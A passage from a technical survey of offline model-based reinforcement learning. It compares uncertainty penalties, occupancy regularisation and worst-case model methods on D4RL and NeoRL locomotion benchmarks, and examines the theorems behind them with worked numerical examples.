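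However, narrow data cannot be the whole explanation. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept MOPO's penalty but searched for better settings on this dataset. Yu and colleagues had scored 24.9 with simulated runs of 5 steps and λ = 1. The score rose to 105.8 with twelve networks, runs of 43 steps and λ of about 39. The original penalty was probably much too weak for this dataset.

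The 2020 scores also come from an older version of the benchmark. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, quote a rerun of MOPO on the revised D4RL data that averages 70.3 over twelve datasets, against 36.7 in the original paper. But MOPO still performs poorly on narrow data. On NeoRL, a benchmark whose logs come from more cautious policies, it averages 28.5, while conservative Q-learning, which uses no dynamics model, averages 56.1.

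### Disagreement between networks

Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where the data constrain them and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement is a more direct sign of missing data than the standard deviation each one predicts. Suppose four networks predict a torso height of 1.0 and a fifth predicts 1.5, all with a standard deviation of 0.05. MOPO's penalty is based on 0.05 and ignores the disagreement. A penalty could instead use the largest gap between two predicted means, which is 0.5. It could also use the ensemble standard deviation, which is the square root of the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, or 0.21 here. None of these penalties helps if all five networks make the same mistake.

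*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) measures the largest gap between the predictions of four networks and treats any state-action pair whose gap exceeds a threshold as unknown. A simulated robot that reaches an unknown pair moves to a halt state, where it stays for ever and receives a fixed negative reward at each step. At −1 per step, the discounted return from halting is −100. MOPO would only subtract λu from that step's reward and let the run continue. Halting prevents the policy from exploiting rewards that the model predicts beyond the threshold, however high they are.

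In theory, a pair is known only if the program can guarantee a small total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics. Given such a detector and enough data, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most the planning error plus

( 2R/(1 − γ) ) · E[ γ^T ],

where R is the largest reward in absolute size and T is the first step at which the optimal policy meets an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 73 if this always happens at step 100 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. The paper also constructs a case in which no offline algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than a logarithmic factor. The detector that MOReL actually runs compares disagreement with a tuned threshold, so it can't guarantee anything about total variation.

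The halt still helped in the experiments. Without it, the same method learned well at first, but on three of four robots its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Learning was steady with the halt, and the policy's return in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real return.

The MOReL paper compares its average D4RL score of 64.4 with MOPO's 36.6, but Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL used the revised datasets, which contain better behaviour. MOPO later averaged 70.3 on the revised data, which is higher than MOReL's score.

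### Disagreement about value

In the telescoping lemma, a model error matters only through its effect on value, but MOPO and MOReL base their penalties only on the predicted states. MOBILE (Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the values of those states. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe MOBILE's penalty as the spread of Bellman estimates across the ensemble. Their version samples several next states from each network, averages Q over each network's samples, and uses the standard deviation of these averages across networks as the penalty.

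Two networks may disagree by half a metre about how far along a track the robot has run. If both positions have the same value, the penalty is zero, whereas a threshold on disagreement between predicted states might stop the rollout. If the networks disagree by two degrees about the tilt of a robot that is about to fall, one may predict a next state with a value of 80 and the other a state with a value of 10, which gives a standard deviation of 35.

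The penalty is already in units of return, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or the range of V to convert a distance into a loss. But it depends on the learned Q, which may be wrong in unfamiliar states. A constant factor also remains, because the theory assumes that some multiple of the disagreement is at least as large as the true Bellman error at every state and action.

### Penalties based on the data alone

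Other stand-ins ignore what the networks predict and ask how much data lies nearby. Count-MORL (Kim and Oh, 2023) starts from a genuine bound, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Suppose that the true dynamics are among M candidate models, and that the log contains the pair (s,a) n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation distance between the fitted and true dynamics at that pair is at most

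√( 2 log(M/δ) / n ).

For a thousand candidate models and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.43 after 100 visits to a state-action pair and 0.043 after 10,000. The total variation bound on the return starts to be informative for the walking robot when the error bound falls to 0.01, which would take about 184,000 visits to a single pair. Robots never repeat a pair exactly, so the program groups similar pairs with hash codes and counts the visits to each group. A large count for a group doesn't bound the error at each of its members, so the guarantee is lost again.

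*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps MOPO's framework but bases the penalty on a learned distance. It fits a variational forward model, which predicts through a compressed latent representation, and measures distance with the metric this model induces. A learned metric might avoid having to choose units by hand, but a metric learned from the log is least reliable where the log has no coverage.

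ScorePen-MORL, the method of Liu and colleagues, penalises the gradient of the data density p(s,a). A diffusion model learns this gradient by adding noise to recorded pairs and predicting the noise. For simulated transitions only, the program then subtracts

β |∇ log p(s,a)|²

from the value target, with a tuned weight β. If the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gradient at distance x from the centre has size x/σ², so the penalty grows with the squared distance. It also rises steeply at the edge of the data, where Liu and colleagues argue that counts and ensembles are inaccurate.

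Their theorem uses this gradient to limit the count-based bound, provided that a short step along the gradient leads to where data are dense. That condition can fail, for example, exactly halfway between two equal clusters of data, where the gradient is zero and so the penalty vanishes even though there may be hardly any data. This problem affects only a narrow region, because the gradient is larger a short way to either side.

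### Lowering values without estimating error

COMBO, from 2021, extends conservative Q-learning to simulated data without estimating model error. It lowers Q at the states and actions that the model generates and raises it at recorded ones. These effects cancel for pairs that are equally common in both sets of data, but the value falls for pairs that are much more common in simulation. The penalty applies to Q rather than to the reward, and it depends on how frequently unusual pairs appear in simulation, whether or not the model's predictions there are accurate.

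COMBO scored 111.1 on hopper medium-expert and averaged 64.1 on D4RL, far above MOPO's original results. Lu and colleagues considered whether the gap arose because estimates of model error do more harm than good or because of differences in implementation. After they tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the length of simulated runs, their version of MOPO averaged 65.2, about the same as COMBO. An error penalty can evidently compete, though showing this required a separate search for each dataset.

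### Ending simulated runs by energy

MC-ETM, the method of Fang and colleagues, combines a halt with a value-based penalty and replaces the normal distributions with energy functions. Its networks assign an energy E(s,a,s′) to each candidate next state, and the probability of s′ is proportional to e^(−E). An energy function can have a low point at each of several distinct outcomes, such as a foot gripping or slipping, whereas a network that predicts one normal distribution puts its mean between them, at a state that never occurs.

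MC-ETM is trained to give each recorded next state a lower energy than twenty false ones. It makes the false states by compressing recorded next states to five or ten numbers, perturbing those numbers, and turning the result back into states that look realistic, because false states made from random noise are too easy to reject. To predict a next state, MC-ETM starts from a guess and moves it towards lower energy in small, slightly random steps.

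If the energy is still above a threshold when these steps end, even the best available next state looks implausible, so the program cuts the run short and counts no value beyond that point. Below the threshold, it applies a penalty like MOBILE's, using five networks with ten sampled next states each. The resulting bound has one term for each mechanism:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β E[ Σ γ^t u(s_t,a_t) ] + ( 2R/(1 − γ) ) · P(π* enters the high-energy region).

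The sum includes only the low-energy pairs along the path of the optimal policy π*. The bound assumes that βu is at least as large as the Bellman error at those pairs. This assumption is weaker than MOBILE's, which covers every pair, but it still concerns networks, and nobody can check it offline.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 10 if the optimal policy enters the high-energy region in 5 per cent of runs. Unlike MOReL's bound, this term does not shrink when the policy enters late. For a policy that always enters at step 500, it is 200, whereas MOReL's limit was 1.3. Assigning zero reward after a run is cut short is pessimistic only when future rewards are not negative, since otherwise a policy could avoid them by ending the run.

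On the revised D4RL data, MC-ETM averaged 80.8, barely more than MOBILE's 80.0. Fang and colleagues removed parts of the method on the three medium datasets:

| Medium dataset | Full method | Ordinary false states | No cuts | No value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 98.7 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| Halfcheetah | 76.9 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

The penalty on disagreement about value matters most. Cutting runs helps less, at least once that penalty is in place.

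### How well do the stand-ins follow the true error?

Lu and colleagues compared six stand-ins with the squared error of the predicted next state. In one test, they trained networks on one dataset and evaluated them on datasets recorded by other policies on the same robot. In the second, which was closer to actual use, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. They then set the real simulator to each state visited in the model and compared its next state with the model's prediction. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a stand-in ranks all the errors correctly and about 0 if it is uninformative.

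| Stand-in | Halfcheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL from one network to the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

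The sixth stand-in, the ensemble variance, did almost exactly as well as the standard deviation. MOPO's penalty does better than its derivation suggests, though the ensemble standard deviation beats it in every column. The two measures that compare whole probability distributions are nearly useless on halfcheetah. Even the good stand-ins do clearly worse there on policies that exploit the model, which are the policies a penalty most needs to work on.

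A correlation of 0.8 is also much weaker than admissibility, which requires that the penalty never underestimate the error. Lu and colleagues tested how well each penalty identifies the largest 1 per cent of errors. The best average precision was 0.27, where perfect detection scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.01. A threshold low enough to catch most of the worst errors would therefore also flag many harmless steps.

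The same experiments show that the ensemble standard deviation is better at identifying large model errors than at identifying steps far from the data. A simulated step whose error is among the largest 10 per cent has a higher standard deviation than a random step from the rest in 90 per cent of comparisons. For the steps furthest from the recorded data, the figure is 79 per cent. A model penalty can thus leave a policy free to visit unfamiliar regions where the model is accurate, as Yu and colleagues intended.

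Chen, Yan and colleagues tested whether penalties respond to missing data. They chose 1,000 transitions from a walker2d dataset, found about 50,000 recorded points close to them, and retrained the networks after deleting growing shares of those points. MOPO's penalty in the affected regions hardly changed. This fits the earlier analysis, since the spread a network predicts need not widen when data are removed. The same formula did respond when they applied it to networks trained by their own method, so a penalty's sensitivity to missing data depends on how the networks are trained as well as on the formula.

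Fang and colleagues report an ordinary (not rank) correlation of 0.79 between energy and prediction error on halfcheetah-medium. They made their unfamiliar samples by adding noise to the data, and these may be easier to recognise than the states a policy finds when it exploits the model's errors.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites work in which inaccurate estimates of model error often reduce performance. Yu and colleagues tested most directly whether a more accurate estimate leads to a better policy, by using the true prediction error as the penalty. On halfcheetah-mixed, this raised the return from 6,406 to 6,984, but removing the penalty gave 6,409, so the usual estimate had not improved the average return there. On halfcheetah-jump, where a penalty was essential, the true error gave a slightly lower return than the estimate (3,819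 against 4,017). Even a perfect estimate of the error in the next state would evidently bring limited gains on these two tasks, and it still wouldn't show which errors affect the return.

### Scores on D4RL and NeoRL

The D4RL averages below cover twelve revised locomotion datasets for three robots, and the NeoRL averages cover nine datasets for the same robots.

| Method | Where the pessimism comes from | D4RL | NeoRL |
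|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | Low values for unrecorded actions, no model | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| MOReL | Halt when networks disagree | 64.4 | – |
| COMBO | Low values on simulated data | 66.8 | – |
| MOPO | Largest predicted spread | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| Count-MORL | Few similar pairs in the data | 78.8 | – |
| MOBILE | Disagreement about value | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MC-ETM | Energy threshold and disagreement about value | 80.8 | – |
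| ScorePen-MORL | Gradient of data density | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| VIPO with MOBILE | Disagreement about value, retrained model | 83.6 | 73.3 |

The last four methods are within four points of each other on D4RL. Their order is uncertain because authors usually tune their own method for each dataset and copy the other methods' scores from earlier papers. ScorePen-MORL has the best score on seven of the twelve datasets in its own comparison. Adding its penalty to MOBILE gave 81.2, slightly less than using the penalty alone. The gaps on NeoRL are wider, but part of ScorePen-MORL's lead over MOBILE there comes from one hopper dataset, where it scored 90.9 and MOBILE scored 51.1.

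VIPO, which has the highest averages in the table, changes how the model is trained and adds no new penalty. It estimates the value of the behaviour policy directly from the logged data and again from data that the model generates, then trains the model's networks to reduce the difference between the two estimates as well as to predict the next state. Chen, Yan and colleagues used these networks in existing methods, leaving the rest unchanged. On D4RL, MOPO's score rose from 70.3 to 74.4 and MOBILE's from 80.0 to 83.6. The average prediction error on held-out data fell by about 30 per cent, although more than half of that reduction came from one dataset, halfcheetah-medium.

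Good results on locomotion don't carry over to every task. In the same paper, MOBILE scored 0 on each of six antmaze datasets, where the only reward comes at the end of a long route. LEQ, a model-based method that is pessimistic about simulated returns but has no explicit error penalty, averaged 61.0. Using VIPO's networks raised its average to 64.9.

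## How can the states a policy visits be kept near the data?

Suppose a wheeled robot stands still in the recorded data, and the learned policy rolls it forward 1 cm at every step. Each action is only 1 cm from the recorded one, so an action penalty stays small, but after 100 steps the robot is a metre from the nearest recorded position. A visitation penalty accounts for this drift, but an offline algorithm cannot run the policy to measure it.

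### The occupancy of a policy

The occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The return is then the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ:

J(π) = E[r(s,a)] / (1 − γ), with (s,a) from ρ_π.

The logged robot stays at position 0, while the rolling robot's average position under its occupancy with γ = 0.99 is 0.99 m. The W1 distance between the positions they visit is therefore 0.99 m, 99 times the distance between their actions.

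A policy can't choose its occupancy freely because, as Zhu and colleagues put it, probability mass enters at the starting states and flows through the dynamics. A state's share therefore depends on how often the policy starts there and how often it arrives from other states.

### What a small distance guarantees

If the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, then r/L_r is one of the functions in the dual form of W1. For any two policies this gives

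|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ L_r · W1(ρ_π, ρ_π′) / (1 − γ).

With L_r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.02, the returns differ by at most 2. The bound needs a smooth reward but not a smooth Q or V, so it holds even for a robot about to tip over. Instability affects the bound only through the distance. For the rolling robot, the distance is about 1 once we include the actions, so the bound on the difference in returns is about 100.

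Total variation gives a similar bound. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) shows that for rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in return is at most the total variation between the occupancies divided by 1 − γ. If we know only that the actions differ by an average total variation of ε in the states β visits, the bound is ε/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

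For example, a walking robot might earn 1 per step while upright. Under β it never falls. The learned policy uses a wrong torque in one step out of a hundred, after which the robot falls and never gets up. The two policies' action distributions differ by only 0.01 in total variation, but under the learned policy the robot spends about half its discounted time on the ground, and the return is 50 instead of 100. The occupancy bound limits the gap in return to about 50, close to the true gap.

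The bound applies to gains as well as losses, so a policy within 0.02 of β's occupancy can beat β by at most 2. A visitation penalty must therefore be weak enough to let the policy improve on the recorded behaviour.

### Replacing real visits with simulated ones

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to maximise Q minus a distance between its visits and the data. They measure visits as long-run shares of time, without discounting, and assume that every policy settles into a single long-run distribution. For the falling robot, that distribution includes only states in which it is on the ground.

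Let ν_β be the distribution of the data, ν_π the policy's long-run distribution under the true dynamics and ν̂_π its counterpart in a learned model. The triangle inequality gives

D(ν_β, ν_π) ≤ D(ν_β, ν̂_π) + D(ν̂_π, ν_π).

Estimating D(ν_β, ν̂_π) directly would take long simulated runs after every change to the policy. Yang and colleagues show that one simulated step is enough. Take any test function g(s,a), and let ḡ be its long-run average under the policy in the model. Let f(s,a) be the total expected amount by which g exceeds ḡ on a run that starts from (s,a). Then f(s,a) equals g(s,a) − ḡ plus the expected f at the next step, and averaging over the data gives

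E_data[g] − ḡ = E_data[ f(s,a) − f(s′,a′) ],

where the model supplies s′ and the policy supplies a′.

For the falling robot, let g be 1 on the ground and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model predicts falls correctly. The log contains no falls, so E_data[g] = 0, while the long-run average ḡ is 1. An upright robot can expect 100 upright steps, so f is −100 when it is upright and 0 on the ground. One step later, the average of f is −99. Subtracting this from −100 gives −1, which equals E_data[g] − ḡ. One step is enough to find the long-run difference because f already includes the later consequences of a fall.

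The other distance, D(ν̂_π, ν_π), concerns the model. Yang and colleagues bound it by the model's average error on the data plus a term that compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones in recorded states. Altogether, up to constants,

D(ν_β, ν_π) ≤ one-step term + action term + model error.

The policy can reduce the one-step and action terms. The model error does not depend on the policy, so the program reduces it beforehand by fitting the model to the log.

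### The theorem's divergence and the code's

In the theorem, D is defined over all test functions whose absolute value stays below a fixed bound, so it is a multiple of total variation, not a Wasserstein distance. The code uses a third measure for training, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their equal mixture.

A discriminator learns to distinguish recorded state-action pairs from generated ones. To generate pairs, the program draws a state from an equal mix of recorded and simulated data and lets the policy choose an action. It then takes one step in the model and lets the policy act again. The discriminator receives both pairs, and the policy learns to make them hard to distinguish from recorded ones while keeping Q high.

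Yang and colleagues justify the change by noting that matching two distributions under one measure effectively matches them under the other. A small Jensen–Shannon divergence does imply a small total variation, but the code applies the divergence to samples one step from the data and loses the scale of f. For the falling robot, the divergence between recorded states and the states one step later is about 0.0035, half a per cent of its maximum, even though the long-run distributions do not overlap. The trained penalty may therefore be too weak against rare mistakes that the robot cannot undo.

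### Scores and ablations

Yang and colleagues tested the method, SDM-GAN, on 16 D4RL datasets with three random seeds. Nine of the datasets are for locomotion, three for navigating a flat maze (maze2d) and four for controlling a robot hand (adroit). SDM-GAN also had to learn the reward function and when an episode ends. The table averages their published scores and includes OptiDICE, which uses no dynamics model and estimates how the best policy's occupancy differs from the data.

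| Datasets | SDM-GAN | TD3+BC | Conservative Q-learning | OptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 61.8 | 68.4 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| Maze2d (3) | 119.7 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 126.4 |
| Adroit (4) | 71.9 | 7.0 | 46.9 | 22.0 |

TD3+BC, which uses a simple action penalty, did better on locomotion but far worse on the other tasks. In the mazes, the logged controller's actions depended on more than the current state, so a policy that looks only at the current state cannot copy them accurately. SDM-GAN's score of 207.7 in the largest maze raises its maze average considerably. In the smallest maze, it scored 36.1, while OptiDICE scored 107.6. Yang and colleagues also tuned the length of SDM-GAN's simulated runs for each task, but used recommended settings for the other methods they ran.

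The ablations show more directly what the penalty contributes.

| Version | Average over 16 datasets |
|---|---|
| Default | 75.2 |
| Penalty four times as strong relative to Q | 57.5 |
| Penalty 2.5 times weaker relative to Q | 67.4 |
| No penalty | 22.8 |
| No simulated data in the training mix | 59.0 |
| Only simulated data in the training mix | 46.2 |
| W1 instead of Jensen–Shannon | 36.9 to 39.3 |

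Removing the penalty reduced the score in the largest maze to −1.4 and all four adroit scores to about zero. But it raised the score on the mixed halfcheetah data from 41.7 to 56.3, so the penalty can hurt performance on varied data. The rows on simulated data do not isolate the penalty's effect, because the same mix also trains Q. The version with no simulated data in the mix still uses the model for the discriminator's one-step samples.

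The W1 result is weak evidence against Wasserstein distances because Yang and colleagues varied only how strictly they enforced the Lipschitz condition and kept the other settings from the Jensen–Shannon version. W1 depends on the units of the states and has no fixed maximum, so the same weight can produce a very different penalty. Zhu and colleagues warn that a Jensen–Shannon discriminator may provide almost no gradient when distributions barely overlap. The code probably avoids much of this problem, since its samples stay close to recorded states and the policy spends the first 40 of 1,000 training epochs only matching the data.

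### How far the data are from the best policy

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Data Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance between occupancies to judge a dataset rather than to penalise a policy. They start from MOPO's theorem, base the penalty on the model's actual error, and replace the neural networks with a nearest-neighbour model. For any state and action, this model finds the closest recorded pair and predicts the state that followed it.

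If the true dynamics are deterministic with Lipschitz constant L_T, the model's error is at most L_T times the distance to that closest pair. Averaged over the simulated visits of the optimal policy π*, this distance is at most W1 between those visits and the data, since no coupling can move mass a shorter distance than to the nearest recorded pair. Hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · W1(ρ̂_π*, ρ_β), with C = 2γ L_V L_T / (1 − γ).

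π̂ is the learned policy, ρ̂_π* is the occupancy of π* in the model and L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. To use the real occupancy ρ_π* instead, He and colleagues add terms for the width of the data and of the action space. They then drop these terms by assuming that ρ̂_π* is about as far from ρ_π* as the data are. This leaves an approximate limit of 2C · W1(ρ_β, ρ_π*) on the loss. With L_V = 10, L_T = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.02 still allows a loss of 79.

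One experiment used ten policies trained to move a four-legged robot in different ways without any task. MOPO was then run on the resulting data for six target directions. Its return averaged 1,150 with data from the best of the ten policies for each direction, 1,189 with data from the best two, and 709 with data from all ten. Combining all ten moves the data away from the states the best policy visits, so the lower return fits the bound.

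But the nearest-neighbour argument does not explain why extra data would do harm, because extra data can only bring the closest recorded pair nearer. W1 rises because computing it requires matching all of the data, including runs in the wrong direction. The drop in return probably comes more from how neural networks and policy training handle mixed data, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover neural models. A visitation penalty measured against the whole dataset has the same drawback, since it discourages a policy from reproducing only the good runs.

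### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the model never predicts the walking robot's fall, so the simulated robot stays upright and its states match the log. The model error in Yang and colleagues' bound is zero, because it is averaged over recorded pairs and the log never contains the wrong torque. The bound then holds only if its action term magnifies a 1 per cent difference in actions into a complete difference in long-run visits. The code's discriminator does not magnify the difference in this way. It can detect the unfamiliar torque, but not the fall that follows.

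Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, address this gap between a policy's behaviour in the learned model and in the real environment. On hopper medium-expert, they found that the transitions MOPO and MOBILE generated in the model largely overlapped the logged data, but the same policies left the region covered by that data when run in the real environment. The policy trained with their own method, DAMO, stayed within that region.

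DAMO starts from the KL divergence between the policy's real transitions and the recorded ones. With occupancies that now include the next state, the log-ratio splits into two parts:

log(ρ_π/ρ_β) = log(ρ̂_π/ρ_β) + log(ρ_π/ρ̂_π).

The ratio ρ̂_π/ρ_β compares simulated with recorded transitions, and a classifier can estimate it. If the classifier gives a transition a 90 per cent chance of being simulated, the ratio is 9, and the program deducts c log 9, or about 2.2c, from the reward, where c is the penalty weight. The ratio ρ_π/ρ̂_π compares real with simulated visits, and the program has no samples of the policy's real visits. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the average of its logarithm with an upper bound, a divergence defined by a convex function F. They then choose the policy to maximise, and Q to minimise,

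(1 − γ) E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + c E_model[ F*( (r̃ + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)) / c ) ].

Here r̃ is the reward after the classifier's deduction, and F* is the convex conjugate of F. The expression requires only starting states and simulated transitions. Zhou and colleagues present it as equivalent to penalising both mismatches.

However, it cannot supply the missing information about real visits. F*(x) is never less than x, and the Q terms cancel over complete simulated runs. The minimum of the expression over Q is therefore at least E_model[r̃], the policy's average adjusted reward in the model, however badly the real robot performs. Any protection against a wrong model must come from the classifier, which can detect unusual simulated transitions but not real falls that the model leaves out.

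Shorter simulated runs reduce the damage from model error but show less about where the policy goes. If the model's average total variation error is 0.01, Fan and Ramadge's bound allows an error of 99 in the return for full-length runs. For runs of about ten steps that start from recorded states, the model's contribution falls to 9, but cutting the runs short adds at most 10 because they visit a different mix of states than full-length runs. The error from differences between the policy's actions and the recorded ones still grows with 1/(1 − γ)², since a ten-step run from a recorded state cannot show where the policy would be after a hundred steps.

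## Should a policy be trained against the worst plausible model or the average one?

Two dynamics models may fit a log of normal walking equally well even though one predicts that an untried torque is harmless and the other predicts that it makes the robot fall. A reward penalty discourages the torque because the models' predictions for it differ. A program can instead keep all plausible models and look for a policy that does well under the worst of them, or on average across them.

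### The least favourable model within a set distance

Let T̂ be the fitted model and J_T(π) the return of policy π under dynamics T. In 2021, Uehara and Sun proposed choosing the policy that attains

max over π of ( min over T in M_ξ of J_T(π) ),

where M_ξ contains all dynamics whose distance from T̂, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is at most ξ. If the true dynamics belong to this set, the inner minimum is a lower bound on the true return, so the general argument for pessimism applies.

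In the earlier example of the leaning robot, the model overestimates the probability of staying upright by 0.05 per step. If the set of plausible models allows for an error of exactly that size, the worst-case return equals the true return, 9.17. The total variation penalty gave −66 for the same error because it assumes that a fall reduces the return by 100. In the worst plausible model, the robot still earns 0 or 1 per step, so its return cannot be negative.

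The lower-bound theorem behind that penalty holds for every model whose total variation distance from T̂ is at most u(s,a) at each state-action pair, not only for the true model. The penalised return is therefore at most the worst-case return over that set, and it may be far lower.

A softer version of the worst case leads to a milder penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, replace the limit on the distance D with a price α per unit, so that the value of the next state becomes

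min over T of ( E_T[V(s′)] + α D(T,T̂) ).

If D is the KL divergence, the minimum has a closed form:

−α log E_T̂[ e^(−V(s′)/α) ] ≈ E_T̂[V(s′)] − Var(V(s′)) / (2α).

Under this approximation, softening the worst case amounts to subtracting γ/(2α) times the variance of the next state's value from the reward. MOBILE's penalty is similar but uses a standard deviation. If the next state is worth 80 or 10 with equal probability, its average value is 45. With α = 100, the exact minimum is 39.0 and the approximation gives 38.9. With α = 10, the exact minimum is 16.9, but the approximation gives −16, which is lower than either possible value.

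*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the corresponding result for W1, in which each predicted next state moves to the state ŝ that minimizes V(ŝ) plus α times the distance moved. If α exceeds the Lipschitz constant of V, any move increases this sum, so the predicted states don't move and the pessimism disappears.

Ni and colleagues also show that methods which bootstrap only from recorded actions, such as IQL, solve a worst-case problem over a set of models in which any unrecorded action may lead to the lowest possible reward for ever. If that reward is −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the resulting return is −100.

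### RAMBO and its adversarial weight

No program can search through all dynamics within a given distance. In *RAMBO-RL* (2022), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes therefore train the dynamics model itself to be unfavourable. The policy maximises its return in the model, while the model's parameters change to minimise

η V(π) − E_data[ log T̂(s′|s,a) ].

Here V(π) is the policy's value in the model. The second term fits the model to the logged data by maximum likelihood, and the adversarial weight η sets how strongly training pushes the model towards outcomes that are bad for the policy.

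The published value of η, the weight on RAMBO's adversarial term, is only 0.0003. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. On halfcheetah medium-expert, the three smallest weights gave similar Q-values, and the two largest drove Q to very large negative values. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05, both for hopper, and on seven at 0.1.

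Varying the weight on the adversarial term between 0 and 0.005 barely changed the scores on any of the nine datasets. Since a weight of 0 removes the term, it apparently contributed little to RAMBO's performance at the published setting. Qiao and colleagues did not test any weight between 0.005 and 0.05, so a useful value may exist there, but a user would have to find it for each dataset.

Part of the instability arises because the likelihood term constrains the model only at recorded state-action pairs, while the value term also depends on the policy's unrecorded actions. For those actions, the model can predict whichever next state has the lowest estimated value, even if the estimate is low only because the value network extrapolates badly. This is the reverse of model exploitation, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting underestimates. Qiao and colleagues add that the gradient is biased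 towards regions where value falls sharply, and that η should in theory adjust during training.

### ROMI's Wasserstein set

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, returns to a set with an explicit radius. They define M_ξ with W1 and state that, for any recorded pair,

min over T in M_ξ of E_T[V(s′)] = E_T̂[ min over ŝ within ξ of s′ of V(ŝ) ].

The right side is much easier to compute because it only requires finding the lowest value within a distance ξ of each predicted state, whereas the left side requires a search over whole distributions of next states.

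The two sides can differ. Suppose, for example, that the model predicts a single next state with value 0, the only other possible state is at distance 1 and has value −100, and ξ = 0.1. Moving 10 per cent of the probability to the other state gives a W1 distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is within the limit, so the left side is −10. The right side is 0 because the other state is more than 0.1 away from the prediction.

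*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) contains a more extreme case, in which a share 1/n of the probability moves a distance nξ. The W1 distance is ξ for every n, so a W1 set permits arbitrarily distant outcomes if they are rare enough.

In the proof, Qiao and colleagues replace the limit ξ with a multiplier μ and turn the left side into

max over μ ≥ 0 of ( E_T̂[ min over ŝ of ( V(ŝ) + μ d(s′,ŝ) ) ] − μξ ).

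This step is valid for a W1 limit at a single pair, under general conditions that *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) gives. In the example, the expression equals −100 + 0.9μ for μ up to 100 and −0.1μ for larger μ. Its maximum is −10, which equals the left side.

The proof ends by asserting that this formula is also the dual of the right side, and that the two sides are therefore equal. But a minimum over individual states can be higher than its dual, because the dual allows a mixture of staying put with probability 0.9 and moving with probability 0.1, while the minimum allows only one or the other.

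Equality does hold for a single predicted state if V is convex. The average position of a mixture lies within ξ, and moving there is then at least as harmful as the mixture. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the matching condition for losses, which must be concave because a loss is the negative of a value. Convexity is a poor assumption for a robot near its tipping point, where the value drops suddenly.

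Convexity also does not guarantee that the two sides agree when the model predicts several next states, because W1 limits only the average distance they move. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and V falls by 10 per unit of distance near the first and is flat near the second. With ξ = 0.1, the W1 limit allows the first state to move by 0.2 if the second stays in place, which lowers the expected value by 1. If each state can move by at most 0.1, the expected value falls by at most 0.5. The two sides agree if V is linear.

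Using the W∞ distance removes the need for any such condition. W∞ is the farthest that any probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, when the mass is moved in the way that keeps this distance smallest. A W∞ limit of 0.1 therefore rules out moving even a small share of the mass to a state 1 away. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst case over a W∞ ball is the average of the worst values within the radius of each point, which is what ROMI computes.

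The limit must also apply to every state-action pair separately. ROMI's definition limits only the average distance over the dataset, although the proof works with a single pair. If the pair in the example makes up a tenth of the data and the model is exact elsewhere, the limit of 0.1 on the average allows a distance of 1 at that pair. All the probability can then move to the bad state, and the left side falls to −100.

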